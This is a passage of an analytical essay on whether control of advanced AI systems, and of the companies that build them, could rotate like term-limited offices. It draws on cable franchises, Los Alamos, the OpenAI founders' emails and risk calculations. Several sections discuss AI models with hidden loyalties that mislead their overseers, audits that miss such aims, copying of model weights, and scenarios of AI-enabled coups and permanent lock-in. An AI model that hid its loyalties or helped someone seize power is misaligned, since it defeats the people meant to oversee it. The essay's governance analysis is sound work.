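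Another economist, Mark Zupan, later found that only 7 of 3,516 American communities replaced their cable company when its franchise came up for renewal. The law was partly responsible, because the Cable Communications Act of 1984 made it harder for a city to refuse renewal (Neeman and Orosel, *Contestable Licensing*, 2004). In formal proceedings, a city could refuse on only four grounds, according to FindLaw's *Cable Franchise Renewal and Local Right of Way Management*. But New York had approved all 370 renewal requests through 1984, so cable companies were hard to replace even before the Act took effect.

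The cable companies don't seem to have exploited this much. Zupan compared 59 renewed franchises with 66 new ones and found significant differences in only two of six terms, the number of channels and the price of the main premium service. He thought companies were protecting their reputations, and that cities could threaten to run the system themselves. Many cities may have been content. Still, more than a fifth of the communities in a survey by Robin Prager reported problems such as major disputes, construction delays or mediocre service.

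A city that wants good, cheap television has no reason to replace a good operator. But rotation is meant to stop anyone from holding control indefinitely, and an auction that leaves the same company in place 99.8% of the time can't do that. A rotation scheme would have to bar the current operator from the next auction.

However, an operator that knows it must leave may behave worse. *Oliver Williamson and asset specificity* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the example of a French company with a thirty-year contract to run an African water system. The company has little reason to maintain the pipes towards the end if it doubts that it will stay, and little reason to serve customers well if it is sure of renewal. A company in its last year of running an AI system might likewise leave security weaknesses for its successor to fix.

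Neeman and Orosel suggest dropping the fixed end date. In their model, a rival can regularly bid for the licence and the current operator can make a counter-bid. If the bids are equal, the regulator keeps an operator that has provided good service and replaces one that hasn't. Good operators can expect to stay, so the licence is worth more to them and they outbid bad ones. This addresses quality but no longer ensures turnover. The model also assumes many rivals with the same technology, which is far from true of advanced AI.

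### Two new operators at Los Alamos

The US government owns the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, and pays a contractor to run it. The University of California had the contract from 1943 until 2006. After repeated security and safety lapses, the government put the contract out to bid. The university still won, as the leader of a group that included the engineering company Bechtel, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos*. Most of the staff kept their jobs but changed employers.

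The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Contract Transition Activities at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2007) found that the government allowed about five months and $13 million for the handover. The $13 million was less than 1% of the laboratory's annual budget of about $2 billion. The new contractor expected to spend about $176 million more than the old one because of higher pay and benefits, larger fees and New Mexico taxes, but the audit doesn't specify the period.

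The fees did rise steeply. The university earned a fixed $5.8 million for its last eight months, according to the *FY2006 Appraisal of The University of California and Los Alamos National Laboratory* by NNSA, the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Feds pick Bechtel/California team to run Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that bidders for the new contract could propose a maximum annual fee of $53 million to $80 million, depending on performance. That is six to nine times the old annual rate. But the National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that higher fees were a small part of the weapons laboratories' budgets and probably not the main cause of their financial changes.

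During the handover, the new contractor inspected the laboratory and reported 58 existing problems, including weaknesses in fire protection, computer security and the safeguards against an accidental nuclear chain reaction. One environmental clean-up would cost $1.7 billion. A new operator has good reason to report everything it finds, because it could take the blame later for anything it missed. A new head of an AI developer should also get a few months to inspect the systems before taking responsibility for them.

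The second contractor could have stayed until 2026, but it missed its safety targets for several years and lost the contract in 2018. *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019), by Congress's auditors at GAO, looked at how the weapons agency accounted for the change. The agency put the cost of the competition at about $14.8 million and said it caused no disruption or delay. It expected to save $76.1 million over ten years, but didn't give the assumptions behind that figure. At the initial price of $11.3 billion for five years, the savings would be about a third of 1% of the cost. The agency also didn't explain how the change would improve safety, which was a main reason for making it.

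Another group that included the University of California won the contract in 2018, so the university has been part of all three contractors. Los Alamos is good evidence that a large technical organisation can change its operator without stopping work, but much weaker evidence about changing who is really in charge. The same government set the laboratory's mission throughout, and mostly the same people carried it out.

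Ownership probably explains much of the difference between Los Alamos and the cable franchises. A new contractor at Los Alamos didn't have to buy a laboratory, whereas a new cable company had to buy or build a network. Rotating the companies that run an AI system would be easier if governments owned the weights and the computers. Governments would also need staff willing to work for whichever company won the contract, and those staff could gain influence as the people above them came and went.

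### Copies of the weights

In October 2006, a few months after the first handover at Los Alamos, police searching a trailer home found classified documents from the laboratory. A worker who had been archiving them had taken them home, some on portable drives. The laboratory's plutonium would have been harder to take, and nobody could make a bomb from the documents without plutonium.

Model weights are more like the documents. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive portable drive. If the head of an AI developer has a copy when he leaves, the successor has no way to prove that it exists or that he has deleted it. To use the copy, he would need computers, which are much easier to get than plutonium because anyone can rent them.

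How much a former head could do with a copy of the model depends on how many computers he has. He could probably afford to run it for himself and a few friends, but serving millions of customers or training a more capable model would require data centres that are hard to hide. The copy would also fall behind as the developer released better models. But he would have no outside limits on how he used it, and he might have left with a version the developer considered too dangerous to release.

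Changing the passwords at a handover does nothing about copies of a model's weights that already exist, so protection against copying has to start when a holder takes office. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a few people might use AI to take power, recommends security that works even against a developer's most senior executives. For example, staff could use a model through a system that records every request and doesn't let them download it. Direct access to the weights would require approval from several people.

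Such rules slow down research, and a chief executive can order his security team to make an exception. A board could instead make the security team answer to someone else. Access could also expire on the last day of a term, so the successor wouldn't have to find every account the predecessor had used. Extending access in an emergency would then need the same approval as extending the term.

The successor also needs to know that the weights he receives are genuine. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from all the weights, as soon as training ends, and storing it in several safe places. Changing even one weight would produce a different code, so the successor could detect changes his predecessor made in his last week. The codes would still match if someone had built a problem into the model before the fingerprint was taken, so this check would miss it.

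### Loyalty to an office or to a person

American military officers swear to support the Constitution rather than the president. Sulla's soldiers were loyal to their general, even after his year as consul ended. An AI system could be like either group, depending on how its developer trains it and what instructions it receives.

Sometimes a system follows a person's views by accident. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI changed Grok's instructions and explained that the model had inferred, from who made it, that it should find out what the company or Musk thought. A new chief executive would want to know about this habit, because otherwise Grok might keep consulting Musk's opinions after he left.

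That case was easy to spot because users could see the searches. Forethought is more concerned about hidden loyalties, where a system appears to serve an institution while secretly advancing one person's interests. A successor who relied on such a system for advice, security or research could hold the post in name only without knowing it, because its reports might leave out whatever the predecessor wanted hidden. If the system also helped to build the next one, the loyalty could outlast several holders of the post.

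Forethought wrote in April 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, because of the technical work involved. Researchers had shown that a model could hide its aims, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Forethought expected this protection to weaken as AI systems did more of the research and fewer people saw how a model was made. That shift has since continued. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems. Code is only part of making a model, and people still direct the work, but fewer people are probably in a position to notice a hidden loyalty.

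### Systems that follow the law

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in sensitive settings such as government should serve the people they work for only within the law, and refuse orders to break important laws, such as those in constitutions and criminal codes. This would restore a safeguard that human staff provide when they refuse illegal orders.

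Forethought also recommends training AI systems to follow the law, but doesn't think this is enough, because some dangerous acts may be legal. For example, there may be no law against a company giving its own product a hidden loyalty. Forethought therefore wants developers to train their systems to refuse to help with hidden loyalties or with getting around security, whatever the law says.

The most important question in a handover is whose instructions an AI system accepts. A system that refused to commit crimes could still do legal work for a chief executive who had left. To prevent this, it would also have to treat the right to give orders as part of the post, and give a former holder's instructions no more weight than any other outsider's.

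Some developers' published rules for their models come close to this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by the role of whoever gives them, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of ordinary users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say on safety. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help. It should also refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks.

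These documents are a good start because they tie authority to a role or a process. But the company writes them and can rewrite them. A founder who controls the official process would still hold authority lawfully, and the constitution would give Claude no reason to treat his ordinary instructions as improper.

The law has the same weakness. After China removed its presidential term limit, Xi's third term was legal. An AI system that obeyed the lawful president would have kept obeying him. AI that follows the law can enforce a term limit only while the limit exists, so the rule for changing the limit matters as much as the system's training.

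### Who checks the systems

A successor can't just ask an AI system whether it is loyal to someone else. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a fairly harmless hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed.

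This evidence is limited to four teams and one model, and someone who wanted to keep power might hide a loyalty much more carefully. But it supports Forethought's view that auditors need to see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and records from its development. A departing head should therefore not be able to decide what records the developer keeps. If he deleted the training data, the successor's auditors might do no better than the fourth team.

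The auditors should be independent of both the predecessor and the successor, because the predecessor would like them to find nothing and the successor might welcome problems to blame on the predecessor. A government institute could do the work, but the government may itself want influence over the system. Forethought suggests that several independent groups test whether a model follows its published rules. It also warns that if one developer gets far ahead, outsiders may lack the tools to examine its models. The successor might then have to depend on the developer's own systems to check one another, including any with a hidden loyalty.

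If the auditors can't decide, the successor could go back to a model from before the predecessor took office, or use a competitor's model for sensitive work until the developer trained a new one. Either could mean giving up months of progress. Developers and governments that already used systems from several companies would lose much less.

### When two people claim the post

OpenAI's board named two temporary chief executives, first Mira Murati and then Emmett Shear, in the five days between dismissing Altman and taking him back. A system built to obey the lawful chief executive would have had to change whom it obeyed three times. Everyone agreed that the board had the legal power to choose, but in Yugoslavia in 1991, when the presidency did not confirm Mesić as its president, a system would have had no lawful head to obey.

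Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal, but has no definite answer. If the system decided for itself, the people who trained it would have a lot of influence over who won. Forethought also warns that leaders could use AI to write legal justifications that would persuade a system to support them.

The system could instead wait for a court to settle the question. Courts are usually better placed to do this, but they can be slow, and the losing side may have appointed the judges. Some courts have helped presidents stay past their term limits.

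While the dispute lasts, the system could operate in a caretaker role, keeping hospitals and payments running. Neither claimant could use it against the other, change its training, or give anyone new access. These limits would favor whoever gained from delay, and a losing claimant might sue just to trigger them. A deadline would reduce that problem. For example, the next person in line could take over automatically after fourteen days unless a court had ruled otherwise.

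Someone has to tell the system who its new controller is. A developer could divide the key that transfers control among several people, such as a judge, a regulator, a trustee, an elected staff representative and an auditor. If any k of n keyholders can transfer control, then k dishonest ones can give it to the wrong person, and n − k + 1 can stop the right person from getting it. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, either takes three people. With a threshold of four, it takes four people to install the wrong person, but only two to block a lawful successor and keep the incumbent in charge. A threshold of three is better if the main danger is that the incumbent refuses to leave.

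## Whether the first holder could end the rotation

Five keyholders can force an incumbent out only if he still needs what their keys control. Rulers have so far depended on soldiers and officials, who can change sides, as Burkina Faso's army did against Compaoré.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could free a ruler from the need for other people's cooperation. In one of its scenarios, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody settles what they should do if his orders are illegal. He could later order them to carry out a coup that human soldiers would have refused to join. He might not need the whole army, since some of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 used only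 a few battalions, which kept other forces from intervening.

The head of an AI developer could instead exploit early access to its new models. Developers use new models internally for months before selling them. As models become more dangerous, fewer employees will probably have access to them, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted access, saying it makes him more productive. If AI systems had also replaced most of the company's researchers, he and a few colleagues might be the only people who knew what its best model could do. Forethought thinks such a group could use the model to hack a country's military robots, or to design and build weapons in secret.

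Someone who takes power in an ordinary coup depends on the officers who helped him, and they may remove him later. Someone with enough obedient AI systems could replace those officers, and Forethought thinks he might then stay in power indefinitely. This requires AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, which Forethought described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time.

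*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a general condition for when institutions can protect the weaker of two parties. They can do so only while

D + C > B,

where D is how much the stronger party depends on the weaker one, C is what a conflict would cost the stronger party, and B is the share of output that the weaker party needs. The paper is mainly about people and AI systems, but it also considers the case where AI remains a tool and the stronger party is the people who control it. Suppose the public needs 30% of what the economy produces. A ruler who would lose 50% of output in a general strike and another 10% in a conflict has good reason to let them have it. If AI does nearly all the work, a strike might cost him only 2%. If output has also grown tenfold while a conflict costs the same as before, the conflict costs him 1%. Only his goodwill would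 then protect the public's share.

### How long it could last

Most dictators eventually lose power. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people can do could change this. People die, forget a regime's aims and reinterpret them, so the aims drift from one generation to the next. A computer can store many copies of a detailed description of a ruler's aims and use each copy to correct errors in the others, and AI systems could go on pursuing those aims after the ruler's death. They think such a regime could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if no rival were strong enough to overthrow it.

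*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes some tools a regime might use. It could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI staff with fresh copies. It could use AI to search surveillance footage and detect lies, which would help it find opponents before they organised. Two governments could also let AI systems enforce a treaty between them, which might keep binding them even after both regretted it.

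With tools like these, the first person to control very powerful AI might not even need to stay in the post. He could retire on time and leave behind systems that kept enforcing his policies and that none of his successors could change.

### Which terms AI changes

A holder leaves on time if life after office is worth at least as much to him as trying to stay. The value of trying depends on how much he values staying in power, his chance of success and the penalty for failure. AI could affect all four quantities.

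| Quantity | Possible effect of advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Value of staying (S) | Higher, because control reaches more of people's lives and may never have to end |
| Chance of success (q) | Higher, because fewer people have to cooperate |
| Penalty for failure (P) | Lower, if an attempt such as planting a hidden loyalty looks like a technical fault when someone finds it |
| Value of leaving (L) | Higher for someone who keeps a copy of the model, lower for someone who fears what his successor will do with it |

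A holder becomes more willing to leave only if leaving becomes more valuable to him, and he may gain that value by keeping some of the power he was supposed to hand over.

### An offer of temporary control

In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit that needed billions of dollars for computers, and its founders were negotiating over a company that could raise the money. Musk, its biggest backer, wanted to run the company. That September he wrote in an email that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He proposed to appoint four of the seven directors, while his co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would hold the other three seats. The board would then grow to twelve or sixteen people, and at sixteen he would have a quarter of the votes.

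Under Musk's plan, his control would have changed quickly only if he still wanted it to. Adding a director would have required the agreement of all but one of the existing directors, so any two members of a seven-person board could have kept a newcomer out. Musk would have appointed four of the seven.

Sutskever and Brockman objected a week later. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", meaning AI that can outperform humans. They worried that as the company got closer to building it, he would keep his control "despite current intent to the contrary". They also disagreed with his claim that their greatest power was their ability to leave, saying that a company on track to AGI would be much more important than any individual. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.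 He left the board in 2018.

These emails are real, but they come from one side of a lawsuit. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that the court case brought them to light, and OpenAI (2024) published its own selection in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) says that the other founders "refused to bow to Musk's demands for control". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman, one of the people Musk was suing, told a jury that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. When the others asked what would happen if he died, Altman said, Musk suggested that he might pass control to his children. Musk testified that he was the largest backer and thought his share of the company should reflect that.

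Sutskever and Brockman also had doubts about Altman. In the same email, they told him they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Six years later, Sutskever was on the board that dismissed Altman but could not prevent his return. Refusing Musk's terms had stopped Musk from controlling OpenAI, but it had not given the board a reliable way to remove Altman.

A promise to give up control is easy to make while control is worth little. Musk would have had to keep his promise as OpenAI's technology became valuable. For the same reason, an AI company founder who offers today to step down in ten years should sign a commitment he cannot cancel.

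### How long a term is when AI moves fast

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time are longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months, using an 80% success rate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months.

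If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubles 3 times in a one-year term and 12 times in a four-year term, making the tasks 8 times and 4,096 times as long. Suppose AI can complete 16-hour tasks when a holder takes office. After one year it could complete 128-hour tasks, or about three working weeks. After four years it could complete tasks that would take one person about 33 years.

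The four-year figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. Even the starting point is uncertain. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it says its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In March it had corrected its method, which cut the results for recent models by up to 20%. The doubling time also depends on the period chosen. Over the whole period since 2019, METR's figure is about 196 days, which would give seven or eight doublings in four years instead of twelve. The tasks are mostly software work with clear right answers, so the results give little direct evidence of how much power a system gives its owner.

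MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI which can replace human researchers would probably fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At that speed, a four-year term would cover at least forty years of ordinary progress. Hadshar warns that elections could then come too rarely to have much influence.

Shorter terms could reduce this risk, but they leave a newcomer little time to use what he learns. A rule could instead require a review of the holder's powers whenever the developer trains a much more capable model. Permission to use a model without supervision, for example, might be harmless in his first month but dangerous in his thirtieth. The term could also end after two years or two major models, whichever came first, so that the holder could not extend it by delaying a release.

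### Ten holders, ten chances

Shorter terms mean more holders, and each of them is another person who might refuse to give up power. Suppose every holder independently has a 2% chance of seizing permanent control, however long he serves. If p is that chance and n is the number of holders, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The risk is 18% with ten holders and 40% with twenty-five, compared with 2% for a single holder who stays for life. It approaches certainty as the rotation continues. If the first holder turns out to be careful and decent, rotation also replaces a person whose character everyone knows with one whose character they can only guess.

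This is a strong argument, but a holder who never leaves has already ended the rotation, even if he does no harm. The calculation also assumes that he is no more dangerous after thirty years than on his first day. Caesar became more dangerous to Rome the longer he commanded in Gaul. So suppose that a holder's chance of seizing control is 0.1% in his first year, 0.2% in his second, and so on. The table shows the total risk over forty years under each assumption and under both together.

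| Length of term | Holders in 40 years | 2% for each new holder | Risk that grows with tenure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 55% | 4% | 57% |
| 4 years | 10 | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| 8 years | 5 | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| 40 years | 1 | 2% | 56% | 57% |

When both risks exist, changing the holder every year is about as dangerous as keeping one person for forty years, and terms of four to eight years are much safer than either. If each new holder adds a risk a, and the yearly risk grows by b for every year he serves, the safest term is roughly √(2a/b) years. Here that is √(0.04/0.001), or a little over six years.

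Nobody has measured these risks, so the result shows only what the choice depends on. Advanced AI probably raises the risk that comes with each new holder, because he would not need years to make the systems loyal to him. That favours fewer handovers. The danger also grows each year as systems become more capable, but replacing the holder does not reduce it.

The 40% figure also depends on the holders' risks being independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safeguards have a flaw. If they do, each holder has a 20% chance of using it to seize control, and otherwise no holder can. Each holder's risk is still 2% on average, but the total is about 9% for ten holders and 10% for twenty-five, and it can never exceed the 10% chance that the flaw exists. Finding the flaw would help much more here than reducing the number of holders, and a successor who inspects the systems might find it.

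### The danger at the end of a term

Term limits also give a holder a deadline. If AI keeps improving, the systems he controls will be most capable on his last day, so if he is tempted to seize control, he knows that he will never have a better opportunity.

Fear of the next holder can add to the temptation to stay. The earlier holder valued staying at 100, life after office at 5 and the penalty for failure at 10, so he tried to stay whenever his chance of success was above about 0.14. If he also thinks there is a 10% chance that his successor will seize permanent control, and values living under that at −100, then life after office is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100, or −5.5, and he tries to stay whenever his chance of success is above about 0.04. A well-meaning holder could reason this way and believe he was protecting everyone.

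Reducing a holder's powers before he leaves would give him less opportunity to seize power on his last day. For the final six months, the rules could require him to get his successor's approval for every major instruction, which would also give her time to learn the job. Forethought thinks many people would seize power only if they happened to have an easy chance, so a modest obstacle could prevent a large share of attempts.

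### Limits that apply to every holder

The risk of a seizure is much lower if nobody holds power alone. Suppose a council of five controls the systems, and changing whom they obey takes three votes. If each member independently has a 2% chance of being willing to join a seizure, the chance that three or more are willing is about 0.008%. Over twenty-five complete changes of membership, the chance that this happens at least once is about 0.2%, compared with 40% for single holders. But members talk to one another, and if a single willing member had a 10% chance of winning over two colleagues with money, threats or arguments, the chance of a seizure over the same period would be about 21%. Members should therefore come from different institutions and owe their seats to different people. For military AI, Forethought recommends that orders pass through several officials, perhaps with a judge who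 can veto them.

A rule could also forbid any holder or council from taking actions that a successor could not undo. These might include training a system to obey a named person, deleting earlier models, and signing an agreement that AI systems would enforce forever. Some irreversible choices are unavoidable, though. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, but keeping them secret during a war might also have permanent consequences.

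AI systems could help enforce such a ban by refusing to break it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar idea, in which the United States guarantees that its AI systems will not help it trample on others. Each system would refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. The paper warns that steering one system's behaviour is already difficult, and that steering many generations would presumably be harder. Developers would also have to give up much of their ability to correct a system's goals, which is an important protection against accidents. And someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. An unchangeable, AI-enforced ban on lock-in would itself be a form of lock-in, since its writers would have decided the matter for everyone after them.

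Powers that expire avoid this problem. The US constitution bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time, so a president who wants to keep an army needs Congress to keep voting for it. A holder's computing power, direct access to the weights and emergency powers could lapse in the same way unless another body renewed them. He would then keep depending on other people, as the condition D + C > B requires. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* connects its result to proposals to govern AI through control of chips and data centres. Such control limits the holder only if someone else can switch the computers off, because computers in data centres he owns would keep running after his permission expired.

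Whoever can switch them off also gains power. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar describes this problem with several safeguards. Audits for hidden loyalties make it harder for a company to take over a government, but they could also remove a company's way to stop a government that was abusing its systems. Government oversight of developers has the opposite drawback. She compares the task to writing the US constitution, where each check needed another until the framers decided that the whole was balanced enough.

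People accept limits most easily before they know who will have to obey them. Forethought argues that at that stage even the most powerful leaders should want strong protection against coups, since any of them might be the victim. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power may be possible only if people start on them before AI begins to speed up research.

Suppose the head of an AI developer values sole control over the most powerful AI at 100, a place in a rotation at 30, and life under a rival's sole control at 0. He prefers the rotation as long as his chance of winning sole control is below 30%. With five evenly matched developers, each has a 20% chance, so all five should agree to rotate. If one pulls ahead and has a 40% chance, its head will refuse, even though his agreement matters most. In 2017 nobody had advanced AI, but everyone at OpenAI knew that any limit on the controlling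 owner would apply to Musk.

### Doubts that control could last

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls this kind of lock-in one of the weakest points in his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

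Past dictatorships have also fallen, and in the interview Hadshar partly credits their rivals. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union was losing a visible competition with states that ran things differently. She worries that a single power ruling the whole world would have no such rivals.

A would-be permanent ruler also faces the difficulty that *Demonstrating Restraint* describes. He needs his systems to stay loyal while each generation builds the next, which may be as hard as keeping them law-abiding. He could avoid the problem by only making copies of a model he trusted. But this would be safe only if nobody else were still improving their models, because his would otherwise fall behind. One person therefore seems much more likely to lock in his rule after defeating his competitors than before.

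These doubts apply mostly to very long periods of control. A holder who kept control for forty years would end the rotation for most of the adults who had expected to see it work, even if it resumed after his death.

### Whether rivals are enough

If competitors already prevent any one developer from dominating, term limits may not be worth their drawbacks. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider whether a country, rather than a developer, could gain a decisive military advantage by building AI far more capable than people. They think this would take a sudden leap in capability, because other states could run their own projects and roughly keep up with gradual progress. They also warn that AI able to give a country such an advantage would give the people who controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to contain.

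How well rivals can protect people therefore depends on how fast AI is improving. A developer six months behind the leader is one and a half doublings behind at the four-month rate, so its models can complete tasks about a third as long as the leader's models can. If AI research became automated and task length doubled every month, the same gap would be six doublings, and the leader's models could complete tasks 64 times as long. Forethought lists ways a leader could extend such a gap, including buying up chips, lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, and sabotaging them. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for security, which would end the competition.

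Rivals might also stop competing. Hadshar suggests that several powers could divide the world's resources among themselves and have AI systems enforce the deal forever. Those powers would have no reason to insist that any of them step down.

Even strong competition does not remove leaders. Rivals limit what Musk can do with Grok, but they cannot make him leave SpaceX. Competition is more useful for protecting rotation, because if someone refused to hand over control of one developer, the others could resist. Hadshar and MacAskill would therefore rather an international body hired several competing developers than merged them. Their model is Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. If the head of such a body refused to leave, he would control its contracts but not the developers' models.
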